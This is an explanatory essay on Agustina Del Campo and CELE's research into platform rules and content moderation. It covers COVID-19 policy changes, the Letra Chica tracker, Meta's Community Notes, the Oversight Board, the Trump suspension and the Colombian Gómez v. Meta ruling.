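# Agustina Del Campo and CELE on Platform Terms of Service and Private Content Moderation

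## Platform rules and how CELE came to study them

Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Instagram moderate content when they remove, restrict, label or demote users' posts, or suspend users' accounts. They do this under rules they write themselves. Agustina Del Campo, a human rights lawyer, has studied those rules since at least 2017 as director of CELE (the Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión y Acceso a la Información), a research centre at the Universidad de Palermo law school in Buenos Aires.

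### One post, two removals

Suppose a woman in Buenos Aires writes on Instagram that a local builder bribes city inspectors, and calls him a rat. The builder wants the post removed.

He can go to court, where a judge applies a law that a legislature debated and passed in public. The woman learns of the suit, answers it, perhaps brings evidence about the inspectors, and receives a decision with reasons. If she loses, she can appeal, sometimes as far as Argentina's Supreme Court. In September 2026, that court ruled on a dispute between two Instagram influencers, which Cappiello (2026) reported in *La Corte Suprema intervino en una guerra de influencers*. A lower court had forbidden one of them, or her followers, to disparage the other. The Supreme Court overturned the order because it was imprecise.

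The builder can instead report the post to Instagram. A moderator or software then checks it against Instagram's harassment rule, which the company's staff wrote and can change. Nobody has to find out whether the builder pays bribes, since the word "rat" may be enough to break the rule. The woman may get a notice, and she may be able to appeal to the company or, in a few cases, to the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions. After that, she can post her accusation on another site.

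The comparison makes courts look somewhat better than they are, since lawsuits are slow and expensive, and no judiciary could hear every complaint that a large platform receives in a day. But it separates three questions that people run together when they say a post was "taken down": who wrote the rule, who decided that the post broke it, and what the speaker can do next.

The company's rules come in two documents. The terms of service are the contract a user accepts in order to use the platform. The community standards, also called community guidelines or, in Spanish, *normas comunitarias*, are the published rules on what users may post. CELE's authors often use "terms of service" for both. *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions*, which Del Campo co-wrote with González Mama, Zara and colleagues, abbreviates both as ToS. The difference matters little for the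 paper's purposes, because the company writes both documents and can change them without anyone's approval.

These rules and the law prohibit only some of the same things. Del Campo gave three examples in CELE's *Content Moderation and private censorship* (2017), which she wrote alone. Child pornography is illegal everywhere. Blasphemy is an offence in some countries and legal in others. Aggressive or disrespectful language that falls short of harassment is unwanted but legal. The builder's "rat" is disrespectful language of this kind, while the charge of bribery, if false, might well be unlawful. A platform could therefore delete the post because of the word "rat", which a court would have allowed. Del Campo also explained that a company does not simply follow local law in each place because a large social network operates as a single unit across many legal systems and needs common norms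 to function.

### Why companies moderate, and what left them free to do it

The first reason platforms have rules is commercial. Large social media companies sell advertising, so they need many users who stay for a long time and advertisers who are content to appear beside what those users post. According to González Mama and colleagues, the early rules served to keep out content that might put advertisers off. Such content can drive users away too. The paper quotes the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who expected that an unmoderated service would soon become "a cesspool of hate and porn" and lose its public. This account describes incentives without measuring them, but it helps explain why platforms under the same law have different rules on nudity, which a purely legal account cannot do.

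Platform rules are also shaped by companies' concern for their reputation with governments and the public. Del Campo, Garay and Zara (2025), in *CELE submission to the Office of the Special Rapporteur*, recall that Facebook revised its privacy settings and terms of service after the 2016 elections and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had harvested users' data. They describe moderation as the product of competing pressures, and on this view the rules were never neutral and should not be expected to be. A company protects its operations and profits, and will make some effort to stay on good terms with states whose markets matter to it.

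Companies had incentives to moderate, and they could do so with little fear of lawsuits largely because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996. Under *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), no court may treat a provider as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. If the builder's case arose in the United States, he could sue the woman, but not Instagram, for defamation. A second clause protects providers from liability for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material that they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the constitution protects that material. The woman would therefore have a poor case against Instagram too.

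The word "considers" makes the company's own view of the post decisive, provided that it acts in good faith, and "otherwise objectionable" can cover almost anything. The phrase "good faith" appears only in the statute's clause on removals, so a platform that leaves a post up does not have to show good faith to rely on the first clause. Del Campo and her co-authors, however, write as though good faith were a condition of the whole protection.

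Congress still cared what platforms carried. One of the law's aims, according to the official text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, was to remove disincentives to develop blocking and filtering tools for parents. Legislators expected companies to clean up their platforms, and removed a legal risk of trying. The European Union's e-Commerce Directive also limited intermediaries' liability in 2000, and González Mama and colleagues add that free trade agreements often spread the model further. As a result, according to Del Campo, Garay and Zara, companies could host enormous amounts of material without approving each piece beforehand, and could set their own limits on it.

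American courts have since narrowed the protection. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of posts on the statute at the news site Techdirt, includes a post by Masnick on the ruling. He objects that the statute's real value was in getting baseless cases dismissed as early as possible. If he is right, platforms may still win such cases but spend much more defending them.

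### What human rights law asks of a state

The judge in the first version of the story works under a constraint that the moderator does not. Argentina has ratified treaties that protect freedom of expression, and its courts, like its congress and its ministries, must keep to them. Three treaties recur in CELE's work: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (Article 19), the European Convention on Human Rights (Article 10) and the American Convention on Human Rights (Article 13). Each allows a state to restrict speech, but only on conditions that lawyers call the three-part test:

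- **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to foresee what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose that the treaty lists, such as the reputation of others, national security or public health.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The state must need the restriction to achieve that aim, and must choose the means that does least harm to speech.

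Writers count the parts differently, and some list necessity and proportionality separately, but the content is the same. The quarrel between the influencers shows why precision matters. A person ordered not to "disparage" someone cannot tell which statements would violate the order, so she will probably say less than the law would have allowed.

Article 13 of the American Convention goes further than the other two treaties by prohibiting prior censorship, which means stopping speech from circulating rather than holding the speaker liable afterwards. The only exception allows a state to regulate children's access to public entertainments. Del Campo noted in 2017 that European law may accept a preventive measure as a legitimate remedy even though the American Convention forbids it. A company with one set of rules for the world has to operate under both legal systems.

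The treaties require states both to respect rights, by not interfering with them unlawfully, and to ensure them, by taking steps so that people can enjoy them. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, the second duty includes protecting people from private persons or companies that would impair their free expression, but only so far as the right is "amenable to application between private persons". One of the hard questions in CELE's work is how much that qualification limits the duty when the private party is a platform.

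Companies do not ratify treaties, and states have tried for decades to negotiate one on business and human rights. González Mama and colleagues attribute the deadlock to disagreement between transnational companies' home countries and the countries that host them. In the absence of a treaty, there are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, issued in 2011. They call on a company to identify and mitigate the risks its business poses to human rights, and to remedy harm where possible. Del Campo, Garay and Zara call this a duty, while the later paper, which Del Campo and Zara also co-wrote, calls the framework voluntary and non-legal. The two descriptions are compatible if "duty" means something the United Nations expects of a company, even though a court won't enforce it. The woman whose post has gone could cite the Principles in a complaint to Instagram, but they would give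 her no right to sue.

Voluntary principles can still change what companies do. Several companies set up human rights teams and began commissioning assessments of their own effects on rights. Legislatures can also turn parts of the framework into law. The European Union drew on it for the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online intermediaries, which places extra duties on the largest platforms.

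### CELE and Agustina Del Campo

CELE began in 2009 and made freedom of expression on the internet a separate research area in 2012. Most of its tools come from the law that binds states. Its Legislative Observatory, for example, assesses Latin American laws and bills against the three-part test, and by the end of 2025 the database held 370 laws and 1,907 bills, according to CELE's *Informe de actividades*. CELE also studies company rules. Its *Annual Report 2024* dates a separate line of research on private regulation, built around the UN Guiding Principles, to 2020. The centre also produced Letra Chica ("small print"), a project that tracked changes in the platforms' rules.

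Del Campo came to the subject from international litigation. She earned a law degree at the Universidad Católica Argentina and a master's at American University's Washington College of Law. There, according to the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington policy institute, she ran a project that took freedom of expression cases to the Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights, which apply the American Convention. She joined CELE as a researcher in 2012 and became its director in 2016, according to her CELE profile, *Author Augustina Del Campo*. Until May 2024 she was also vice chair of the board of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics, investors and advocacy groups. She has therefore worked more closely with the companies than most of their critics have, which readers may want to consider when weighing her views on what can be expected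 of them.

The main texts, with their authors, are these:

- **December 2017.** Del Campo writes *Content Moderation and private censorship* for David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, who was preparing a report on how companies regulate content.
- **May 2019.** CELE publishes *Internet y derechos humanos III*, which Del Campo compiled. The volume reprints the 2017 submission in Spanish, with CELE's comments on a Twitter proposal about dehumanising content and a study of Facebook's planned Oversight Board.
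- **April 2021.** Del Campo, Schatzky and colleagues publish *Mirando Al Sur* (2021), on intermediary liability and content moderation in Latin America. Two of the four authors, Laura Hernández and J. Carlos Lara, belong to the organisation Derechos Digitales.
- **July 2025.** Del Campo, Vladimir Garay and Nicolás Zara send their submission to Irene Khan, Kaye's successor as rapporteur.
- **September 2025.** Del Campo, Zara and Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, CELE's deputy director, publish "Are Risks the New Rights?", on the DSA, in a European law journal.
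- **October 2025.** Álvarez Ugarte, writing alone, publishes "Bad cover versions of law", on voluntary human rights obligations and content moderation.
- **2026.** Matías González Mama, Zara, Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte write *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions*, CELE's Research Paper No. 75, on the state-like powers of platforms.

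## How platforms change their rules, and how Letra Chica tracked them

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have written some rule changes into their community standards, announced others only in blog posts or executives' remarks, and made a few without announcing them. By contrast, when Argentina's congress amends a law, the government publishes the new text, with a date, in an official gazette. CELE tracked the platforms' changes through Letra Chica, a project it ran with Linterna Verde, a Colombian non-profit that studies digital public debate.

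In a December 2020 post, "Construyendo Letra Chica", CELE explained that Letra Chica was needed because most users never notice the community standards. The project monitored the three platforms' standards, explained the changes and put them in context. During the pandemic, it also kept a page on COVID-19 rules, which it was still updating in February 2021.

Letra Chica seems to have stopped not long afterwards. CELE's list of blog posts runs into 2026, but no post dated after June 2021 has the project's tag. Anyone who wants to compare Meta's rules before and after 2025 will probably need another source.

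### What the pandemic did to the rules

The main study built on Letra Chica is by Carlos Cortés and Luisa Isaza, two lawyers trained in Colombia who had already written for CELE on disinformation. Del Campo is not an author. *¿La nueva normalidad?* (2021), which CELE lists in English as *The New Normal?*, examines how COVID-19 affected the three platforms' community standards up to 31 December 2020. Cortés and Isaza left out deepfakes, manipulated media and influence operations, and did not claim to have caught every change. The cutoff also excluded the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, which happened as they were finishing the text.

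Before the pandemic, the companies mostly avoided judging whether posts were true and concentrated on fake accounts and coordinated manipulation. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter, said in 2018 that it would be dangerous for a company like his to be an arbiter of truth, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said much the same a year later. Cortés and Isaza thought that cost and politics explained much of this reluctance, since checking facts is expensive and antagonises parties and governments, but they granted that there were real free-speech reasons too. False news did not break Facebook's rules, but if outside fact-checkers rated an item false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and warned those about to share it.

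In 2020 the companies began to remove much more. From January, Facebook deleted false claims about cures, treatments, essential services and the seriousness of the outbreak, and in December it began deleting debunked claims about vaccines too. It presented the January removals as an extension of an existing rule on harmful content. Cortés and Isaza checked that rule and found that it dealt with physical violence, hoax calls to emergency services and dangerous viral challenges. They concluded that it could be stretched to cover a false cure, but that this reading was neither direct nor obvious.

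YouTube already prohibited videos that recommended dangerous substances. It then added a separate COVID-19 policy that barred users from contradicting the World Health Organization or local health authorities on treatment, prevention, diagnosis or transmission. Its examples of prohibited claims included the claim that 5G networks had caused the virus. Users received a warning for a first breach and strikes for later ones, and they lost their channel after three strikes. A video could stay up if it included enough context, for instance by giving equal weight to what health authorities said.

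Facebook also took measures short of removing posts. It looked for duplicates of posts that fact-checkers had rejected, and notified people who had liked or commented on a debunked post. Instagram restricted some hashtags and stopped recommending COVID-19 accounts unless they belonged to credible health organisations. The accounts it stopped recommending kept their posts online, but fewer people would come across them.

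Advertising works differently because the companies approve advertisements before they run. Facebook banned advertisements that spread panic or guaranteed a cure, then those for masks, hand gel and test kits, and later relaxed part of the ban. Twitter and Google began with a general ban on advertisements that used words related to COVID-19. Google exempted government bodies, so the Trump administration could advertise its response to the pandemic, but Democrats could not buy advertisements criticising it. After Democrats objected, Google widened the list of permitted advertisers in April. Google's YouTube also stopped placing advertisements on videos about the virus, which deprived their makers of income. It later allowed advertisements on such videos again, but only on a limited number of channels.

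The Markup, a news site, showed that advertisers on Facebook could target more than 78 million people whom the company had classed as interested in "pseudoscience". Facebook then deleted the category without announcing it, and the change became known only because journalists had investigated.

### One tweet under changing rules

Twitter changed the most. Cortés and Isaza describe a 180-degree turn, from the platform that intervened least in what users wrote to the one that intervened most.

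In February 2020, Twitter is unlikely to act against her. Its rules cover bots, spam and, since 2019, false information about how to vote. She is a real person with one account, and Twitter has no general rule against false medical claims.

In March, Twitter widened its definition of harm to cover content that directly contradicts the instructions of health authorities. The new list of prohibited content included recommendations of ineffective treatments, even if the treatment was harmless or the recommendation was a joke. Her tweet now breaks the rules, so Twitter can take it down.

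In May the company explained that its response would depend on how certain it was that a claim was false and how much harm the claim could do.

| Type of claim | Moderate potential for harm | Severe potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading: experts have confirmed that it is false or misleading | Warning that covers the tweet | Removal |
| Disputed: its accuracy is contested or unknown | Label below the tweet | Warning that covers the tweet |
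| Unverified: nobody has confirmed it yet | No action | Usually no action; a label if needed |

If health experts have said that gargling does not work, her tweet belongs in the first row. The harm is presumably moderate, so Twitter should cover the tweet with a warning and let people click through to it. But the March list still prohibits recommending harmless, ineffective remedies, so even a careful reader of both announcements could not be sure whether Twitter would remove the tweet or cover it with a warning.

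She would not have found the answer in Twitter's community standards either. Twitter announced both changes on its blog but had still not added them to the standards when Cortés and Isaza finished their study in March 2021.

### Finding the rules, and finding out what happens under them

Cortés and Isaza reported as one of their findings that it was hard to establish where the rules were, how they changed and how the companies applied them. For each measure, they recorded whether it applied an existing rule, whether the company announced it on a blog, and whether it entered the written standards. Facebook took eight measures on ordinary posts across Facebook and Instagram. It announced all eight on its blog and wrote none into the standards as a new rule, although one, labelling and limiting content that fact-checkers disputed, clearly rested on an existing rule. Twitter's four measures on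 ordinary posts also appeared only on its blog. YouTube did better but was also confusing. In the body of the study, Cortés and Isaza write that YouTube put its COVID-19 policy straight into the standards without presenting it as an announcement, but their annex also records a blog announcement.

The companies usually did write their new advertising restrictions into their rules, and Cortés and Isaza remarked that they seemed to take more care over rules for advertisers than over rules for users. One possible reason is that advertisers pay the companies. Another may be that someone has to approve each advertisement in advance, which is difficult without a definite list of what to refuse.

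A user who finds a rule may still not know what it prohibits. Cortés and Isaza could not tell whether the companies meant their standards as complete lists of what they prohibited or as general principles to interpret later. That uncertainty affects whether such rules could ever count as law. Either way, they wrote, the platforms have the first and the last word. Some rules deferred to health authorities, but the companies did not explain how they chose which authorities to trust. In Brazil the authorities openly contradicted one another, and the rules offered no way to decide between them.

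A project like Letra Chica can show what a company's published rules said on a given date and identify promises the company made on its blog but never added to those rules, but it can't show what moderators do. Cortés and Isaza quote the journalist Casey Newton, who wrote that every platform has two policies, the written one and the one it enforces. To measure how far the two differ, a researcher would need to know how many posts the company removed under each rule, what those posts contained, and how often moderators treated similar posts differently, and only the company has most of that information.

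The study's evidence on enforcement comes largely from news reports about politicians. In March 2020, Facebook deleted a video in which Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, recommended the drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. It left up a Trump post making the same recommendation, but in October it deleted another in which he compared the virus to flu. Twitter also removed posts by Bolsonaro and temporarily suspended Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani for promoting the drug, but left Trump's own posts alone.

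The companies could cite exceptions for speech in the public interest. Twitter had written its exception down and limited it to officials and candidates with verified accounts and at least 100,000 followers. Facebook had explained its exception in blog posts and speeches but not in its community standards. YouTube's chief executive said the company would leave up important videos by politicians even if they broke the rules, but a spokesperson later said politicians got no special treatment. None of this explains why one president's endorsement of a drug deserved protection but not another's.

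Cortés and Isaza concluded that the companies seemed to want above all to protect their reputations. This is plausible, though Cortés and Isaza had no internal documents to confirm it. A few such cases are enough to show that enforcement was inconsistent, but not how often. They also reveal very little about ordinary users, whose deleted posts do not make the news. Facebook's and YouTube's regular transparency reports did not fill this gap because they did not cover the use of these exceptions.

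### Commenting on a rule before it takes effect

Letra Chica followed rules that companies had already adopted. In 2018 Twitter took the less usual step of asking the public to comment on a draft rule. Under the draft, users could not "dehumanise" anyone for belonging to an identifiable group, because Twitter held that such language can lead to harm offline. Twitter defined dehumanising language as language that treats people as less than human, for example by comparing them to animals or viruses, or by reducing them to tools for some purpose. The characteristics that could identify a group included race, religion and gender, but also occupation, political beliefs and "social practices".

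Del Campo wrote CELE's reply, drawing on discussions in her postgraduate course on the internet and human rights. She accepted that the aim was good, but objected mainly that the rule covered far too much and took no account of context. Twitter had cited Susan Benesch, a scholar of speech that leads to violence, who treats dehumanising language as a hallmark of such speech. But it did not adopt her qualification that nobody can identify dangerous speech from its content alone, because the danger depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances.

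In one of Del Campo's examples from Argentina, football supporters call fans of the club River Plate *gallinas*, or hens, which the draft rule, read literally, would have prohibited. In another, *potra* and *yegua* both mean a female horse, but people have used *potra* to call a woman attractive, while *yegua* is an insult that implies malice. Software that searched for comparisons with animals would treat the two words alike.

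She also argued that some speech should stay up even when it is dehumanising. Voters need to know when an official endorses a racist image, as a senior member of the Trump administration had done by "liking" one about the Obamas. Satire often depicts people as animals, and a Colombian court had rejected a case against a cartoonist who drew supporters of former president Álvaro Uribe as pigs. Offensive speech can also provoke a useful response. An Argentine rock star had told journalism students that some women need to be raped to enjoy sex. One student posted the interview on Facebook, and despite pressure to block it, the interview led to cancelled concerts and a national debate about sexism.

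The last example supports a narrower conclusion than Del Campo draws from it. The speaker was famous, and the country's press and television answered him. Members of a small minority who receive the same insult from hundreds of unknown accounts cannot expect a similar response, and that kind of abuse was more likely to cause the harm that worried Twitter.

If Twitter adopted the rule anyway, Del Campo wanted it to act only on users' reports, not search for violations with software. It might also require a minimum number of reports, and accept them only from members of the group concerned or organisations that represent it. Limiting who could report would stop outsiders from taking offence on other people's behalf, but Twitter would have to know, or ask, the complainant's religion or sexual orientation, which seems a serious drawback. Her other requests were easier to meet: a written exception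 for newsworthy posts, an explanation to each user of how Twitter had applied the rule, and published figures on removals. It is unclear from the reply alone whether any of this influenced Twitter.

### Meta's changes since 2025

Cortés and Isaza doubted that platforms could go back to saying they did not want to be arbiters of truth. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since said that. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, which lets users add context to one another's posts. In a study of Meta's new policies, Ardissom de Souza and Neubauer note that the company also relaxed its rules on gender, migration and discrimination.

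According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page the company updated in September 2026, a contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful or not. Meta publishes the note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other, based on their past ratings, find it helpful, so a majority alone is not enough. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old, and their ratings count only once they have submitted ten.

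The new system also restricts posts less. Under the fact-checking programme that Cortés and Isaza described, a "false" rating reduced a post's circulation, and Facebook could penalise accounts that repeatedly shared such material. A community note appears below the post but does not reduce its circulation or penalise its author. This clearly benefits users whom fact-checkers have wrongly contradicted, but it also allows false posts that have already spread widely to keep spreading.

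Meta has not fully returned to its pre-pandemic position. It still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes.

In June 2025 Juan Martín Marinangeli wrote on CELE's blog that this was a substantial change in Meta's moderation strategy, with the suspension of fact-checking at its centre. Other Latin American organisations commented when Meta asked the Oversight Board, which CELE has also written about, how to choose countries for the expansion of notes. Derechos Digitales' *Contribución al Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta* (2025) described a global fact-checking programme that Meta was ending, at first, only in the United States. LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 organisations in 21 countries, welcomed notes as an addition to other measures but did not think them sufficient against misinformation. Its members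 are professional fact-checkers and so have a stake in the answer, but the Board, which has no such stake, had similar doubts.

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that notes could improve debate and strengthen free expression if they appeared quickly and in large enough numbers. But delays and the small number of published notes raised "serious doubts" about how well notes could deal with harmful misinformation. The Board advised Meta to leave repressive countries with weak civil societies out of the first expansion until it could show that it protected contributors' privacy.

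Meta had not asked the Board whether notes worked better than fact-checkers, and the Board could not have said much about it. The company had confidentially supplied some figures on notes in the United States, but not the detailed data that an evaluation would need. Much like Cortés and Isaza in 2021, outsiders can read at length about how the system is supposed to work but have little means of checking how it actually works. Meta told the Board that it planned to publish data comparable to what X, formerly Twitter, releases about its own notes.

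By September 2026 Meta had begun testing the system in Argentina and fifteen other Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments are known for not tolerating critics. People in these countries can sign up as contributors, but Meta does not yet publish notes there, and fact-checking continues until the company decides that the new system is working well. For now, Americans may see notes on posts from Buenos Aires, but people there cannot see those notes.

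## Notice, reasons and appeals when a platform removes speech

Once a company has written a rule, a moderator or software has to apply it to particular posts. Lawyers judge this stage by due process, which here means that a user can learn of a decision, know the rule and the reasons behind it, and have it reviewed. González Mama and colleagues object that platforms settle disputes much as courts do, but without the safeguards that bind a state. The woman in Buenos Aires who accused a builder of bribery and called him a rat can lose some of those safeguards at every step on Instagram, though she would have them before a judge.

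### From the report to the notice

Either the builder reports the woman's post or software detects it. Del Campo wrote in 2019 that Facebook no longer relied only on complaints and had automated most of its search for unwanted content, though outsiders could not tell how much of the removal was also automated. In an article on political humour, she and Paula Roko, a CELE researcher, argued that short legal deadlines for removal, like those in Germany's NetzDG law, encourage companies to automate, and that this harms satire. Del Campo advised Twitter to act only on users' reports, which would prevent removals triggered by software but still allow the builder to report the woman's post.

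The moderator who then looks at the post follows internal guidelines as well as the published standards. Facebook changed those guidelines about once a week, making some 2,000 changes a year, according to company figures that Del Campo cited. The woman can read the rule on harassment, but not the instruction on whether "rat" counts as harassment. In her 2017 submission to the UN rapporteur, Del Campo therefore asked companies to publish their rules and to let users see and understand how they interpret and apply them.

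Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) write in *Trust and Safety's Blindspots* that users often have no idea why their content was removed, because platform rules change often and use vague language. Suppose Instagram removes a woman's post that contains both an insult and an accusation. A notice that only mentions harassment would not tell her which one Instagram objected to. If she knew it was the insult, she could delete one word and post the rest again.

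CELE's requests on notice are fairly general. OBSERVACOM, a Latin American organisation that works on media and internet policy, is more specific. Its *Right to defense and repair* calls for a notice to identify the content, state how the company detected and evaluated it, and explain how to appeal. But if Instagram leaves a post up and shows it to fewer people, the person who posted it may get no notice, and so may never know that there is something to appeal. Del Campo included decisions to demote or promote posts among those that Facebook's internal reviews handled badly.

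### Appeals inside the company

In an internal appeal, the platform reviews its decision again, and OBSERVACOM recommends that the reviewer be someone who took no part in the original decision. People who follow content moderation in Colombia closely told ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, that appeals there usually go unanswered and that moderation is neither consistent nor proportionate (*Content Moderation and Local Stakeholders in Colombia*, 2024). Their accounts are impressions and are not based on a count of appeals.

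A company that cannot give every appeal proper attention has to decide which to hear first. In a 2020 post on appeals against private moderation, extracted on its *Platforms* page, CELE suggested that public interest may be most useful for setting priorities, so that an appeal about a matter of public interest could be heard sooner. To recognise such a matter, a company would probably have to combine other criteria, including the local or regional context and whether the person is a public or private figure.

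The woman's case shows why one criterion would not be enough. She is unknown, so a company that looked only at the speaker's prominence would put her appeal near the bottom. Considering the local context would raise its priority, because she is accusing public inspectors of taking bribes. But someone has to read the appeal first, and know enough about Buenos Aires to see why it matters. The approach also disadvantages people whose posts matter mainly to themselves. A shopkeeper who loses her account, and with it her customers, has no obvious claim to public interest and may need an answer sooner than a politician does.

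### What Del Campo asked of the Oversight Board

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would create an independent body to review its content decisions. In a May 2019 submission on the plan, Del Campo considered it interesting but thought it could easily do harm. She mainly feared that Facebook would use the body as a substitute for its weak internal appeals. She insisted that those appeals were the basis of any remedy for wrong or unfair moderation, and that the body should not draw attention away from them.

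She also thought Facebook was promising too much. The draft charter allowed up to 40 members, and the company had 2.7 billion users, so no selection method could make the Board representative. Del Campo instead proposed a technical body, diverse in culture, geography and gender, whose members would know international human rights law, particularly freedom of expression. Facebook already consulted outside experts on safety, but she expected few of them to be experts on speech.

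Del Campo looked to international tribunals as models for the Board's design because they already decide disputes across languages and legal cultures. In arbitration, each side usually helps choose the panel, which builds trust and lets the parties pick people who know the local context, but different panels may interpret the same rule differently. A permanent court such as the Inter-American Court is more consistent and easier to hold to account, but it hears few cases and builds up delays. She leaned towards the permanent court as better suited to Facebook's scale, provided the Board's decisions also governed similar cases in everyday moderation and internal appeals. Otherwise, she warned, problems of access and scale would soon make the exercise irrelevant.

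Four years later, *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (Helfer and Land, 2023) also compared the Board with international human rights tribunals. It argued that much of the scepticism about the Board came from comparing it with domestic courts. This argument seems right about the Board's powers, since an international tribunal also depends on the cooperation of the party it rules against. The comparison is less reassuring about access, because a person normally reaches the Inter-American system only after trying the courts at home, whereas a Facebook user may have had no real hearing before reaching the Board.

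The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020, has some of what Del Campo wanted. According to its *Preguntas frecuentes*, the Board makes binding decisions on whether content may stay up, and checks Meta's decisions against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. Its policy recommendations are not binding. Meta has agreed to extend a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context when technically and operationally feasible, which is much narrower than applying it to similar cases.

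Users in the European Union have another route. Appeals Centre Europe's *Guia de ayuda al usuario del Reglamento de Servicios Digitales* (2026) explains that the DSA lets them appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an outside body, such as the Centre. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares the two systems and credits the Board with making Meta more transparent and influencing its policies. The European bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms, but users have a legal right to bring disputes with many companies to them, whereas Meta created the Board by choice. The woman in Buenos Aires can ask the Board to take her case, but it will almost certainly lack the capacity to hear it.

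### The suspension of Donald Trump

The Board's best-known case began on 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump posted a video and then a written message on Facebook while his supporters were inside the US Capitol. He told the rioters to go home, but also said he loved them and repeated that the election had been stolen from him. Facebook removed both posts under its rule on dangerous individuals and organisations, which prohibited praise or support for people engaged in violence. It also blocked him from posting for 24 hours, and the next day extended the block indefinitely on both Facebook and Instagram.

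Trump knew which posts Facebook had penalized and which rule it had applied, but not how long the penalty would last or what he had to do to end it. Facebook's published rules provided for temporary and permanent suspensions, but not for a suspension with no stated end.

On 5 May 2021 the Board upheld the decision to restrict the accounts, because the posts had broken the rule and the risk of further violence was serious. It rejected the indefinite suspension because no standards governed that penalty. It declined to choose a replacement itself and gave Facebook six months to choose one that its rules allowed. In June Facebook announced a two-year suspension, counted from 7 January, and it restored the accounts in early 2023. The Board had forced the company to set a definite term and explain it, but only after Trump had been off the platform for five months.

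Few users could have obtained even this review. Facebook itself referred the case to the Board, and at the time ordinary users whose accounts it had suspended had no right to do so. Twitter, which also suspended Trump, had no outside body he could appeal to.

CELE's post "El ostracismo de Trump" called the platforms' decision to exclude him a turning point for democracy that nobody yet fully understood. Another post, published after the Board's first rulings, described the Trump case as the most important one still to come. The Board thought a firm line between political leaders and other influential users was not always useful, since either can cause serious harm. A third CELE post accepted that their speech may be equally harmful but said it was not the same, because officials have a duty to speak on some subjects and to tell the truth in some settings, and may face heavier penalties for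 lying.

This is a good reason to treat a president differently from a film star, but it does not settle whether to treat him more strictly. A duty to tell the truth is a reason to remove his falsehoods, but voters need to know what their president says, which is a reason to leave them up. A law can at least specify which duty an official has breached and what follows from the breach, whereas Facebook's rules in 2021 specified neither.

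### Esperanza Gómez against Meta

Esperanza Gómez, a Colombian adult film actress, had more than five million followers when Instagram deleted her account, according to BBC's *Colombian court rules Meta was wrong to bar porn star's Instagram account*. She opened a new one, but the Colombian Constitutional Court recorded in an earlier order, *A064-23* (2023), that she could not continue advertising work that depended on the size of her following. In December 2021 she filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, against Meta and its Colombian businesses. A municipal court in Cali held the claim inadmissible in February 2023.

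On 12 June 2025, in *Sentencia T-256 de 2025*, the Constitutional Court found that Meta had violated Gómez's fundamental rights. She had claimed violations of free expression, equality, due process, and the rights to work and to choose a profession. The earlier order does not list due process among the rights in her original claim, but due process became central to the outcome. The BBC reported that the court found Meta had removed the account "without a clear and transparent justification" and had not treated similar accounts the same way.

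Natalia Ángel Cabo, who wrote the ruling, explained that the court considered platforms' rules legitimate but wanted them to be transparent and to come with a clear process for users. The judges did not tell Instagram what to allow. OBSERVACOM's *Historic ruling in Colombia on platform content moderation* likewise describes a precedent about procedure, not about which content should circulate. The finding on equality goes a little further. Meta can keep a strict rule on sexual content, but if it deletes one account and leaves similar ones up, it must be able to explain the difference. Gómez could see those other accounts, but most users cannot compare their case with anyone else's.

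On 6 April 2026 Meta published the ruling's conclusions, as the court had ordered, in *Colombian Constitutional Court* (2026). It announced on the same page that its request for the full court to annul the judgment was still pending. Meta also sent the court a report on its compliance that day, according to jhoanbaron (2026), in *Meta Submits a Report to the Constitutional Court Following the Ruling*. Gómez had waited three and a half years for the judgment under a procedure that is supposed to be fast.

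It is unclear whether CELE took part in the case. It sent the same court a brief on 18 June 2025, published as *Acción de tutela Solicitudes de tutela presentada por la organización El Veinte* (2025), but that was for a different case, which press freedom organisations and women journalists had brought against Colombia's president. CELE's list of posts on platforms does not include one about Gómez. The ruling matches much of what Del Campo has asked for since 2017, but that is not evidence that her work influenced it.

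### What trust and safety misses

In their July 2025 chapter, Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte expected a ruling of this kind. They wrote that judges in Latin America were close to holding companies accountable for human rights violations, and that only the timing was uncertain. The Colombian court's judgment is dated a month earlier, but the chapter does not mention it.

Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte write about "trust and safety", the technology industry's name for managing harmful content and conduct on its services. The field covers writing and enforcing rules, handling appeals, and cooperating with the police, and it has had its own professional association since 2020. They argue that it favours safety over freedom because no one, at any stage of its history, had a strong incentive to protect unpopular opinions. The law left companies free to moderate, and they wrote rules much broader than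 the law, which reduced their legal risk and pleased advertisers. More recently, laws such as the DSA have turned these practices into duties.

Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte disagree with the legal scholar Kate Klonick, who counted a belief in free speech among the reasons American companies moderate as they do. They argue that such values, if companies hold them at all, are secondary.

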